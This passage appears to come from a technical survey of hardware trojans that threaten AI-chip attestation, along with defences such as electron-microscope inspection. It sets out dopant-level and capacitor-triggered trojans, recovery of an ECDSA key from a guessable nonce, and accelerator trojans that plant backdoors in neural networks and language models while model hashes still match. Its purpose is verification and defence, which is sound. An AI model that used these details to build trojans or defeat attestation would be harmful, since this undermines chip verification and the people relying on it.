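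An attacker who knows about this effect can predict the power use for each possible key and see which prediction fits. For the correct key, the correlation between predicted and simulated power reached 0.997. The same analysis of the clean circuit revealed nothing. Several standard power attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the clean one, partly because the team had simulated all 512 combinations of input and mask to find a location that those attacks would miss.

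In an extended version of the paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that other kinds of power analysis might find the trojan. They add that a saboteur who knows which tests an evaluator will run, for instance from a published standard, can design around them. Testing the circuit's outputs would not reveal the trojan, since they are all correct. To exploit the leak, an attacker must measure the chip's power use at close range, which is easy for a prover who owns the machine.

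### How realistic the designs are

Becker and colleagues drew the altered cells using an open library for a 45-nanometre process and simulated how the leaking gate behaved, but they did not manufacture either trojan. The simulated power readings contained no measurement noise or interference from the rest of a chip, so a real attack would need more measurements. The generator was their own version of Intel's published design, and they do not suggest that Intel's processors contain such a trojan.

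Later work brings related ideas closer to practice. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) reports measurements on two real chips, one of them made on a 65-nanometre process. The trojan adds little or no logic and makes a protected cipher leak when the clock frequency is raised, although the prototypes have some acknowledged shortcomings. Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar (2019), in *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs*, describe a random number generator that works properly until it gets hot and then becomes predictable. Their trojan disables the entropy source itself without adding a gate.

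The foundry's main difficulty may be knowing what to change. Becker and colleagues say the attack is probably limited in practice by the difficulty of reverse-engineering the design and learning the test procedure. Intel's documentation made both easier. NVIDIA publishes much less about its security engines, so a saboteur with only the layout would have to find the right few hundred flip-flops among billions of transistors. A government that can compel the designer to explain the layout would not have this problem.

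*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) scores the severity of attacks that involve reverse engineering, using weights based on expert interviews. The leaking dopant trojan scores 4.16 out of 10 overall, with 7.4 for impact but only 4.0 for ease of exploitation. Reading keys out of a chip's unprotected memory scores 7.36. The scores rest on judgement, but they fit the view that a saboteur would try an easier attack first if the chip allowed it.

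### From a guessable number to the signing key

A weak random number generator is especially dangerous for attestation if the chip signs with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The chip has a private key *d* and a public key *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. For each signature, it needs a new secret number *k*, which is separate from the public nonce that the verifier sends.

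To sign an attestation, the chip hashes the nonce and the measurements into a number *z*. It takes a number *r* from the coordinates of the point *kG*, and then computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *q*.

Here *q* is a large prime fixed by the curve, "mod *q*" means the remainder after dividing by *q*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 mod *q* when multiplied by *k*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*).

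Anyone who receives the attestation knows *r*, *s* and *z*. The equation has two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so it normally gives away neither. But someone who learns *k* can rearrange it:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *q*.

For example, let *q* = 23, *d* = 7, *k* = 5, *z* = 13 and *r* = 9. The chip computes *s* = 6. An attacker who guesses that *k* is 5 calculates 6 × 5 − 13 = 17, then multiplies by 18 (because 9 × 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23) to get 306. Dividing 306 by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the private key *d*.

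The attacker can confirm each guess by checking whether *kG* gives the right *r*. If *k* depends on 32 unknown bits, a computer checking a million guesses a second needs at most about 72 minutes. The attacker needs only one recorded attestation and no physical access to the chip. Anyone who knew the trojan's constants, whether prover or verifier, could then forge reports.

Real signatures need a longer *k* than the generator's 128-bit output. A 256-bit *k* takes two outputs, and if the generator reseeds between them, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations. The attacker can avoid trying them all because *kG* is the sum of one point that depends on the first output and another that depends on the second. They can tabulate the 2³² possibilities for one point and look for a match among the 2³² possibilities for the other. If the generator does not reseed in between, the attacker can compute the second output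 from the first and needs no table.

Without a reseed, a verifier might also notice the problem. Two signatures with the same *k* have the same *r*, so a repeated *r* would probably appear within about 77,000 attestations. Reseeding would raise that number to billions.

Many implementations compute *k* from the private key *d* and the message with a keyed hash, so signing needs no random numbers and someone who doesn't know *d* can't guess *k*. This protects the key from this attack only if *d* came from a sound generator. If the altered chip generated *d*, an attacker can search the possible values of *d* and compare each *dG* with the public key.

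| | *k* from the chip's generator | *k* computed from *d* and the message |
|---|---|---|
| **Key generated on the altered chip** | Exposed through *d* or *k* | Exposed through *d* |
| **Key generated outside the chip** | Exposed by one signature | Not exposed by this trojan |

Generating the key outside the chip is therefore not enough, and it brings back the risk of a copied key. On the H100, the strength of the attestation key depends on how NVIDIA generated the fused secret, while the source of *k* is a separate question.

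Computing *k* from the message also makes signatures repeatable. A tester who loads a known test key can calculate the exact signature a correct chip should produce, so any error in the hashing or arithmetic would show. The test would not reveal a trojan that leaks the key through power consumption.

### Making dopants visible

The 2013 paper concluded that an evaluator who could not see dopants could not establish that any chip was clean enough to serve as a golden reference. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the dopants are distinguishable under a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

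They examined a real chip, made on a 180-nanometre process, with an array of cells whose function depended only on their dopants. The cells were designed to stop competitors from copying circuits, but they use the same principle as Becker's trojans, so the chip also shows that fixing a gate's output with dopants works in silicon.

Sugawara and colleagues polished the chip down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors' terminals. They then used passive voltage contrast, an effect engineers already used to find faults in chips. At a suitable setting, the microscope's electron beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged unless electrons flow in from elsewhere. A contact joined to a large conducting region receives plenty of electrons and looks bright. If a boundary between n-type and p-type silicon isolates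 the contact, it stays charged, pulls escaping electrons back, and looks dark.

N-type or p-type dopant can lie in either kind of well, which gives four combinations. At a magnification of 6,000 or more, all four had different brightnesses. At 1,500, p-type dopant in an n-type well appeared white and the other three appeared black. That is the normal combination in a p-MOS transistor, and both of Becker's trojans replace it with another in some of the transistors they alter. The lower magnification might therefore be enough to find the trojans, at least on a chip like this one.

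Imaging the contacts at the lower magnification takes about as much effort as imaging the lowest metal layer. Distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification, so the inspector needs 16 times as many images to cover the same area. Sugawara and colleagues give this as the maximum increase, counted in images of a single layer.

Others have been less optimistic about the result. Dubrova and colleagues cite the factor of 16 but still consider detection extremely difficult in large modern designs. Hepp and colleagues wrote as recently as 2026 that an SEM cannot detect these changes, but the same case study lists passive voltage contrast as a countermeasure.

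### Imaging a whole accelerator

Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the lower magnification requires 5.16 images per 1,000 gates, or about 77 for an AES circuit of 15,000 gates. They expect the ratio to hold for more advanced processes. If it does, and if a microscope takes one image a second and a gate averages four transistors, the imaging times would be roughly as follows.

| Area imaged | Images at lower magnification | Images to separate all four combinations |
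|---|---|---|
| Root of trust with 1 million gates (assumed size) | 5,200 (1.4 hours) | 83,000 (23 hours) |
| Whole H100, 80 billion transistors | 100 million (3.3 years) | 1.7 billion (52 years) |

A verifier could save time by imaging different regions on different microscopes. If the trojan is in the masks, the regions can come from different chips. Still, covering a whole accelerator would be a very large job. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) leave dopant-sensitive imaging out of their study of routine SEM inspection because they expect uniform images of an entire die to be costly and difficult to obtain.

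Imaging only the root of trust looks practical by comparison. The verifier would have to image the random number generator, the key storage, and the circuits that hash and sign, wherever they are on the chip. It would also need the layout file to find these parts and to know which dopant belongs at each contact.

More importantly, the contrast may not be visible on current chips. Sugawara's chip had flat transistors made on a 180-nanometre process. The H100 has much smaller, fin-shaped transistors, and factories typically build the terminals of such transistors by growing new material instead of only implanting dopant. This could make a dopant swap harder to carry out, but it also makes the 2014 images weak evidence of what an inspector would see on an H100.

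Some newer work is encouraging. EDFA (2025), a magazine for engineers who analyse chip failures, describes removing material from the back of 10-nanometre chips so that an SEM can show the n-type wells before anyone disturbs the wiring, but seeing the wells is easier than checking the dopant at each terminal. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) addresses a more basic problem, contamination from the air as a sample is moved to the microscope, by combining the milling equipment and the microscope in one system.

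Sugawara and colleagues point out that imaging methods that expose hidden trojans also expose circuits that honest chipmakers have hidden to protect their designs. A chipmaker that uses dopants this way would have to show the verifier which cells it had disguised, because otherwise the inspector could not tell them from sabotage.

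## Trojans built with analog triggers or added logic

Becker's dopant trojans add nothing to the chip, but they have no trigger. Keeping a trojan inactive until the right moment usually requires adding something to the chip, which an inspector might find. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reduced that addition to about the size of one standard cell. Its trigger counts events with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, instead of the digital logic a conventional trojan would use.

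### A trigger that stores charge

The A2 trojan lets an ordinary program take full control of a processor. The saboteur taps a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1 in normal use but that a program can switch rapidly on purpose. Each switch adds a little charge to a capacitor in the trojan, and the charge leaks away while the wire is quiet. If the wire switches fast enough for long enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the trojan changes the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges.

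The circuit actually uses two capacitors. While the wire is at 0, the smaller one charges to the supply voltage, *V*_DD. When the wire goes to 1, the smaller capacitor connects to the larger one and they share their charge. If the larger capacitor starts at voltage *V*, it rises by

Δ*V* = *a*(*V*_DD − *V*), with *a* = *C*_small/(*C*_small + *C*_large),

where *C* is capacitance. The steps shrink as the larger capacitor fills. Without leakage, its voltage after *n* switches would be

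*V*_n = *V*_DD(1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ).

For example, suppose the supply is 1 volt, *a* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5 volts. The first switch adds 0.1 volts and the second adds 0.09. The seventh brings the total to 0.52 volts, which fires the trigger.

Now suppose that the capacitor leaks 0.5 volts per microsecond. Near the threshold, each switch adds only about 0.05 volts, and that much leaks away in a tenth of a microsecond. A wire that switches fewer than about 10 million times a second will therefore never fire the trigger, however long it continues. For a leak rate *r* and a threshold *V*_th, the minimum switching rate is roughly

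*f*_min = *r*/(*a*(*V*_DD − *V*_th)).

Real leakage increases with temperature and voltage, and Yang and colleagues found balancing the leaks to be the hardest part of the design. But leakage also resets the trigger, so a few stray switches during normal use do not add up.

### The fabricated chip

Yang and colleagues added A2 to the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had a foundry make the chip on a 65-nanometre process. They tapped the wire that signals a division by zero, which normal programs rarely attempt. The attack program divides by zero 500 times in a loop, then reads a register that always appears as zero to unprivileged programs. If it reads any other value, it has gained control. A second version has two triggers, one for signed division and one for unsigned, and the program must alternate between the two kinds of division until both triggers fire.

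A2's trigger is about as wide as a large flip-flop, and it fits into the gaps that layout software leaves between cells. A digital trojan designed for comparison needed 91 cells. A2 also needs one small gate on the reset wire of the flip-flop that holds the privilege bit. Reset wires have no strict timing limits, so the extra gate does not disturb the processor.

In simulation, the trigger slowed the tapped wire by 1.2 picoseconds, about 0.03% of a clock cycle, and used at most half a microwatt. The processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts running ordinary programs, and the team's power readings varied by 3 microwatts either way, so a tester measuring total power could not have noticed the trojan.

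According to their conference slides, Yang and colleagues had 100 chips made from a 2.25-square-millimetre design, at $5,000 to $10,000 per square millimetre. They tested ten. Both versions of the attack worked on all ten chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered either version.

The team also measured separate copies of the trigger, wired directly to the chip's pins. One design used ordinary transistors, and the other used transistors with a thicker insulating layer, which reduces leakage.

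| Trigger design | Switching rate (million per second) | Switches needed, average of ten chips | Switches needed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transistors | 120 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Ordinary transistors | 34.3 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Ordinary transistors | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Thick-insulator transistors | 120 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Thick-insulator transistors | 9.2 | 11.6 | 13 |
| Thick-insulator transistors | 1.9 | 13.5 | 12 |

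When the wire switched 10.9 million times a second, the trigger did not fire on two of the ten chips with ordinary transistors, presumably because those two leaked more than the others. After the wire stopped switching, the trigger stayed active for about 1 microsecond in the design with ordinary transistors and about 5 microseconds in the other design. The simulations matched the measurements closely enough that a saboteur could probably design such a trigger without making a test chip first.

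The experiment is weaker evidence that an attacker could find the right wires. Yang's team laid out the chip themselves, so they knew which wire to tap and which flip-flop to attack. They acknowledge that a contractor doing the layout would know this too, but that a foundry would have a harder job. It would have to recover the netlist from the layout and identify the privilege bit without signal names. The team did identify the bit in a netlist that lacked them, by running programs that changed the bit at known moments and looking for a flip-flop that changed at the same times.

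The trigger would work with other payloads. In a root of trust, the saboteur might target a bit that records whether a firmware signature was valid or whether debugging is off. The prover would still need a way to switch the tapped wire rapidly, which is easy on a processor that runs the prover's programs but harder on a security engine that accepts only a few commands.

### Why simulation and tests miss it

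If the foundry adds the trojan, it does not appear in any of the designer's files, so simulating the design cannot reveal it. Even if a layout contractor adds it earlier, a digital simulator cannot represent a half-charged capacitor because it treats every wire as 0 or 1. Circuit simulators calculate voltages, but they are far too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. An engineer could run one on only the suspicious part, but would first need to know where it was.

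Functional tests rarely switch the same wire many times in quick succession. The guided tests of Chakraborty and colleagues drive each rarely active wire to its rare value perhaps 1,000 times, but these events are spread over a long test, so the charge in an analog trigger would leak away between them. Testing the chip at a reduced clock speed would make detection even less likely.

The tester must also notice that the trojan has fired. Most programs run identically with or without special privileges, so a test could fire the trojan and still pass. A tester who knew about A2 could reasonably look for the one-trigger version on a well-documented processor by repeating each unusual instruction in a tight loop and then checking the privilege bit. The two-trigger version would require trying pairs of instructions.

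Yang and colleagues doubt that microscope images would help much, because the added cell looks like thousands of others. Their doubt is fair for an inspector looking for something odd, but the task is easier with the layout file, which shows empty space or filler where the trigger sits. The team suggests concentrating on the area around flip-flops that hold security-critical bits.

### Monitoring the wires

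A2 fires only after a normally quiet wire has switched many times, so a chip could include a circuit to detect the switching before A2 fires. *R2D2*, by Hou, He and colleagues, presents a circuit that counts how often a guarded wire switches within a fixed window of clock cycles and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a threshold.

In Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, the team worked out how to set the threshold. The worst case is a burst of switching that falls half in one window and half in the next. If the trojan needs *n* switches, the threshold *A* must therefore be no more than *n*/2 to guarantee detection. For fast bursts, their formula for the detection rate is

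- 0 if *n* ≤ *A*,
- *n*/*A* − 1 if *n* is between *A* and 2*A*,
- 1 if *n* ≥ 2*A*.

Researchers put an A2-style trojan into an ARM-compatible processor, along with a monitor that raises an alarm when a guarded wire switches too often, and had the chip made on a 130-nanometre process. In simulation, the trojan needed 180 switches to fire, and the monitor, with a threshold of 64 switches in 256 cycles, raised the alarm before the trojan could act. On the fabricated chip, the trojan changed a register from 0 to 1, and the monitor produced its interrupt when a test program switched the guarded wire rapidly. The monitor takes up only about 80 gates.

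The test was easy because the team guarded the wire to which they had attached the trojan. Yang's original triggers fired after about 7 to 14 switches, so a threshold of 64 would miss them. To guarantee catching a trigger that needs seven switches, the threshold would have to be three. That might work for a wire that almost never switches, but a wire that switches in 4% of cycles would normally switch about ten times in every 256-cycle window, causing false alarms. A shorter window would reduce the false alarms but miss triggers that can fire at slower switching rates.

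Hou and colleagues argue that a defender can tolerate some false alarms, since the processor only has to pause and check whether any critical bit has changed. They also note that a digital counter is more precise than a capacitor, which gives the defender an advantage in setting the threshold.

The designer must choose in advance which wires to guard, and estimate how often those wires switch in normal use and how many switches a trojan is likely to need. A saboteur who can work out the guarded wires from the layout will tap a different one. The team suggests connecting the monitor to many wires and choosing a secret subset after manufacture, but their chip did not include this feature. The saboteur could also disconnect the alarm, so the designer can switch guarded wires after manufacture to check that the interrupt arrives on the right clock cycle.

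Using the monitor for attestation is also difficult because its settings are in registers that privileged software can change, and its interrupt goes to the processor. In a verified data centre, the prover controls the privileged software and could raise the threshold or ignore the alarm. The chip would therefore have to include the alarm in its signed reports, which means relying on more circuitry from the same foundry.

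### Adding logic to a finished layout

The A2 experiment did not establish how quickly someone inside a foundry could alter a layout they had never seen before. Perez and Pagliarini (2021) timed this in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. They assume a single rogue employee who has the customer's finished layout, the foundry's cell library and standard design software, but not the customer's source code, netlist or timing requirements. The employee has to recognise one encryption circuit in the layout but does not need to understand the rest of the chip.

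The method relies on the engineering change order, a feature of design software that lets engineers make small late corrections without redoing a layout. The attacker extracts a netlist from the layout (17 minutes), estimates the chip's speed and power use (48 minutes), and has the software place and wire the trojan in spaces that held filler (6 minutes for four trojans). The attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing time, compared with more than 6 hours for an attacker who rebuilt the layout from the extracted netlist. These figures leave out the time spent finding the encryption circuit by eye. The AES cipher's regular structure makes it easy to spot, but Perez and Pagliarini expect other circuits to be harder.

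Their payload leaks a secret key through the chip's power use. It contains a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously and draws more current the faster it runs. Whenever the encryption circuit finishes a job, the trojan goes through the key two bits at a time, and each pair sets the oscillator to one of four speeds. A 128-bit key takes 64 steps. Someone measuring the current can read off the bits without the statistical analysis that the dopant trojan requires.

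Perez and Pagliarini had the chip made on a 65-nanometre process with four encryption circuits, two for AES and two for a smaller cipher called Present, each with its own trojan. They loaded a key whose first eight bits were 11-10-01-00 and saw four distinct current levels, in the same order as the bit pairs. They repeated the measurement three times for each circuit on all 25 chips, and the attack succeeded every time. Differences between chips had little effect, because a chip that draws more current also has a trojan that draws more.

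They measured under favourable conditions, with only one encryption circuit powered at a time and, in the example they show, the chip's clocks stopped. The steps between levels were as small as 2 microamps in some circuits and about 60 in the largest. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of amps, so an attacker would probably have to measure very close to the circuit or average many repetitions. A prover who owns the accelerator could do both.

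This trojan is much larger than A2. It raised the share of occupied space from 75% to 78% in one AES circuit, and from about 70% to more than 80% in the Present circuits. Perez and Pagliarini expect that taking the chip apart would reveal it. A careful tester might also notice the current changing after every encryption, although a rarer trigger would hide that.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

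Both trojans occupy space that the layout software left empty, so one defence is to fill it. A proposal called BISA fills every gap with circuits that test themselves, so that the chip fails its test if any are removed. Yang and colleagues object that A2 needs only one replaceable cell, and that the self-test would have to cover every gate perfectly. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that filler circuits would need to raise occupancy above 95%, and would increase the chip's idle current by perhaps 40–50%.

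Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested layout defences against trojan insertion in a contest. Fourteen teams registered, and four, with 23 designers in total, qualified. Each team defended layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits on a 7-nanometre process, and three attackers tried to insert 36 trojans that leaked data, caused errors or wasted power. The organisers estimate that the defenders spent 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. The layouts used an academic model of the process and were never manufactured, but they had to satisfy realistic rules for timing and manufacture.

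The organisers banned filler cells and unused spare cells because an attacker can delete them without consequences. The defenders shrank the layouts, added working components, lengthened wires and shifted cells to break up the gaps. They raised occupancy from 53% to as much as 88% on a circuit called CAST, and reached 95% on SHA256. Several teams also improved the original designs' speed or area, partly because the organisers had deliberately left room to do so.

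Tighter layouts often completely blocked the simplest attacks, which place a trojan in the remaining gaps without moving anything else. But the attackers could also make room by deleting unnecessary signal boosters, shrinking oversized gates and letting the software move the original cells. This let them place every trojan in every layout, although most of the results broke a manufacturing or timing rule. On CAST, the winning team had eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent sites, but the attackers still inserted one of the data-leaking trojans without breaking any manufacturing rule.

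The attackers kept improving their methods after the contest. Across 108 combinations of trojan and layout, using the best layouts from the top three teams, the number of insertions without any violation rose from 1 to 18. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that manual repairs would bring the success rate to 45% for the contest methods and 84% for the improved ones. The estimate is partly a judgement because they repaired only some of the layouts and used a rule of thumb to decide which others were repairable.

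The organisers told the attackers which registers held secrets and what timing limits applied, so the attackers did no reverse engineering. They also did not have to hide the trojans from anyone examining the finished chip. Even so, the contest results contradict earlier claims that a trojan cannot fit once a layout passes a certain occupancy. The trojans added less than 0.5% to the number of cells.

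A tight layout might still help a verifier. If the saboteur can only make room by deleting, resizing and moving existing cells, the chip will differ from its layout file in many places instead of one. This should make the change easier to find under a microscope, unless the saboteur can avoid needing extra space by using look-alike cells of the kind Dorschel and colleagues study.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

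A saboteur could also make an attestation misleading by leaving the attestation circuits alone and altering the part of the chip that runs the AI model. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) used a trojan of this kind to plant a machine-learning backdoor, which makes a model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when the input contains a certain pattern.

The main obstacle is that the factory makes the accelerator long before anyone knows which model it will run. Warnecke and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. First, the saboteur builds in a trojan that can replace a few of a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), but leaves the replacement values blank. Later, someone obtains the model, works out which parameters to change, and loads the new values into the trojan.

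One trojan was tested on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running a traffic-sign recognition model on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can reprogram. This type of accelerator cannot hold a whole model, so it loads the parameters in batches from outside memory. The trojan compares each batch's memory address with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan swaps in its own values as the batch enters the accelerator's internal memory.

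The trojan can store only a few values, so the team looked for a backdoor that needed few changes. They adjusted only the model's last layer, penalized each change to the original parameters, and designed the pattern to excite a single artificial neuron strongly. In software, seven changes were enough for the backdoor to work 90% of the time. On the accelerator, which stores parameters less precisely, 30 changes gave a success rate of 78.15%, and further changes raised it only to about 83%.

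The pattern covered 6.25% of the image and made the model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on the same hardware. The trojan added less than 1% to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down. The paper describes the 30 changes as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this percentage fits 30 out of the roughly 44,000 parameters in the last layer, and the share of the whole network would be much smaller.

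Checks of the model file find nothing because the altered values exist only inside the accelerator. The file's hash still matches, and programs that scan for backdoors read only the clean parameters. An attestation that included a hash of the model would also be misleading, because the signature and hash would both be correct even though the chip had computed with different numbers.

This is more useful to a chipmaker sabotaging a rival state's models than to a prover hiding a violation. A prover attesting to an approved model while running another would have to replace nearly all the parameters, which is more than a small hidden memory could hold.

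Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software. That would expose the backdoor only if the test inputs happened to include the pattern. Shuffling the order in which the accelerator receives the parameters would stop this particular trojan from finding its targets but would not reveal its presence.

The team also loaded the new parameters by reprogramming the FPGA. A manufactured accelerator would need a hidden way to receive them, which the demonstration did not include. This would take extra circuitry that could reveal the trojan. The team argues that the rest of the attack would work on manufactured chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture.

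If someone adds such a trojan at the design stage, the designer might search the netlist for it with software trained to recognise trojans. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* tested representative detectors that treat a netlist as a graph of connected gates. The detectors failed to find the sample trojans that the paper's tool had placed in large designs. The test used only design files.

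More recent attacks divide the backdoor between the chip and the model. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), the attacker alters the model's parameters as well as the hardware, so the trojan only has to compare a few bits. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. Its trojan added four lookup tables (the basic logic units of an FPGA) and six flip-flops to an FPGA version of an open-source design for running such models. The design software estimated that this increased power from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. In simulation, between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs failed to activate the trojan. The design's name suggests that it runs a model with only 260,000 parameters, so the relative overhead is weak evidence of what a trojan would add to a data-centre chip.

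Splitting the attack makes the hardware change smaller, but it puts the altered parameters in the model file, a weakness that Warnecke's team had avoided. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original can detect the change by comparing hashes, so the attack is most dangerous to someone who downloads a model from a source they cannot check.

*FINN-Tro* (2026), which concerns gaps in the verification of one type of inference accelerator, cites 2025 papers on trojans in accelerators for transformers, image-recognition networks and spiking neural networks. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) proposes a trojan that makes the circuits for multiplying and adding wear out early. The saboteur, who may be a foundry or a block supplier, wants the chip to pass factory tests and start making errors only after the customer deploys it. A verifier who tested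 such a chip on delivery would see correct results, and might later have trouble telling sabotage from ordinary ageing.

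## Trials of electron-microscope inspection

The A2 trigger and the gates that Perez and Pagliarini added to their cipher chips both fit where the layout file shows empty space or filler, so an inspector who compares every cell on the chip with the file should be able to find them. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of inspection on four chips, with one group of researchers planting changes and another searching for them. The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. Dorschel and colleagues later found the other three in the same images, but they also identified pairs of cells that this kind of inspection cannot tell apart.

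### How the comparison works

A chip's cells lie underneath all the wiring, so the inspector reaches them from the back. Puschner and colleagues milled away silicon with a computer-controlled machine, then etched the back with choline hydroxide until the cells were visible to a scanning electron microscope. The most useful features in the images are the vias, small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wires and appear as bright dots. A logic cell has several vias, while a filler cell normally has none.

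The microscope photographs a small area at a time, producing thousands of tiles that overlap by 10%. Software uses the overlaps to stitch the tiles together, then has to align the result with the layout file. An image taken from the back of the chip is mirrored and may also be rotated. Small stitching errors had made the rectangular chip slightly trapezoidal in the image, so the team marked its four corners and stretched the layout to fit. They then corrected the remaining offsets in different parts of the chip.

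Next, the software cuts out the image of each cell at the position given in the file. If the file lists a filler cell, the software looks for vias. If the file lists a logic cell, it compares the image with that of another cell of the same type, first using the whole picture and then, if necessary, only the vias. The inspector does not need a golden chip because the reference images come from the chip being inspected. A person reviews whatever the software flags.

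According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the team's published software, a run of the analysis takes less than two hours on a modern laptop, although the data for all four chips fills about 300 gibibytes.

The inspection also requires little information about the design. The team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains reduced layout files that show only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. A chipmaker could give a verifier a file like this without disclosing the wiring or what any cell does, though the images would still reveal a good deal about the design. The verifier would also need to know that the reduced file came from the reviewed design, since a dishonest chipmaker could prepare one that matched an altered chip.

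### Forty planted changes

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips during his doctoral work, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. They could not alter finished chips, so they altered the files instead, as innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each change was a single cell at a random position, and the searchers did not know what the changes were or where to look. Altering the files instead of the chips makes little difference when comparing the two, but it means that the trial contained no working trojans.

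The file for each chip had ten changes. In four places, it showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, as if a saboteur had added the cell. In the other six, it listed a different logic cell from the one on the chip, as if a saboteur had replaced the original. Puschner and colleagues reported the following results.

| Chip | Cells | Area (mm²) | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Microscope time |
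|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software raised 517 false alarms across 3.4 million cells, or about one for every 6,600. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row.

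The searchers found all 16 added cells, with only 21 false alarms. This is good evidence that imaging could reveal A2, despite Yang and colleagues' doubts. A2's trigger has to connect to the wires, so it would have vias where the layout file shows none.

Replaced cells were harder to find, and the method missed half of them at 28 nanometres. The team blamed noisy images and hoped that a better microscope, a clean room or machine learning would help. With only six replacements per chip, chance could have strongly affected the results. Finding three out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A method that missed 39% of replacements would still find all six about one time in 20.

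### Measuring how alike two cells look

The 2023 trial did not show whether the misses came from poor images or from cells that really do look alike. A better microscope would solve the first problem but perhaps not the second, so the answer affects what a verifier should do. To separate the two, Dorschel and colleagues reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias.

The researchers took 50 examples of each type from the images, lined them up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dust or noise rarely creates a false dot in the same place in most examples, so this produced a clean pattern for each type even when individual images were poor. They checked the patterns by eye and had to correct fewer than 10%.

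They then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. Cells of different widths are hard to exchange without disturbing their neighbours, and exchanging cells with the same function would achieve nothing. The software shifts one pattern over the other until as many vias as possible coincide, allowing an error of half the smallest feature spacing. The similarity score is

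similarity = matched vias / all vias in both cells.

In the paper's example, 12 of 16 vias match, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means every via in each cell has a counterpart in the other.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.50 at 28 nanometres, where five pairs scored exactly 1. Four of these pair an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they match. The two cells in each pair give opposite outputs, so Dorschel and colleagues call such swaps "invisible inversions".

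The 90-nanometre library also had an XOR–XNOR pair with a score of 1. In the 40-nanometre library, the identical pair was the two cells that supply a constant 1 and a constant 0. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pair, but its most similar pair scored 0.97.

The five pairs at 28 nanometres contain nine cell types, because one buffer belongs to two pairs. By the paper's counts, these types make up about 9,600 of the chip's 1.47 million cells. That is less than 1%, but a saboteur may need only two or three of them.

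### Searching the same images again

The new method flags a cell if its vias fit some other type clearly better than the type listed in the file. The 2023 method measured only how well the cell fitted its listed type. The change makes the search less sensitive to dirt, because a false dot usually worsens the fit with every type by a similar amount.

Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells on the four chips, including the three that the first team had missed. Better analysis was therefore enough to find those three without a better microscope.

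| Chip | False positives for replaced cells, 2023 method | False positives for replaced cells, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

The paper reports that the new method reduced false positives on three of the four chips, but its figures show a reduction on only two. At 65 nanometres, the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, so the researchers recommend using them together. The work ran on a laptop, and the slowest step, extracting the vias from the 28-nanometre images, took 20 hours. Manual review took two to four hours per chip.

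The first team's detection of all 24 replacements is encouraging, but the team had picked them at random, which a saboteur would not do. Dorschel and colleagues therefore also tested exchanging the cells within each library's ten most similar pairs. For the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, the method missed a very high share of the exchanges. Even at 65 nanometres, where no two patterns are identical, it missed about half the exchanges for two of the ten pairs. Gohil and colleagues found the same weakness in functional tests.

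### Why sharper images would not help

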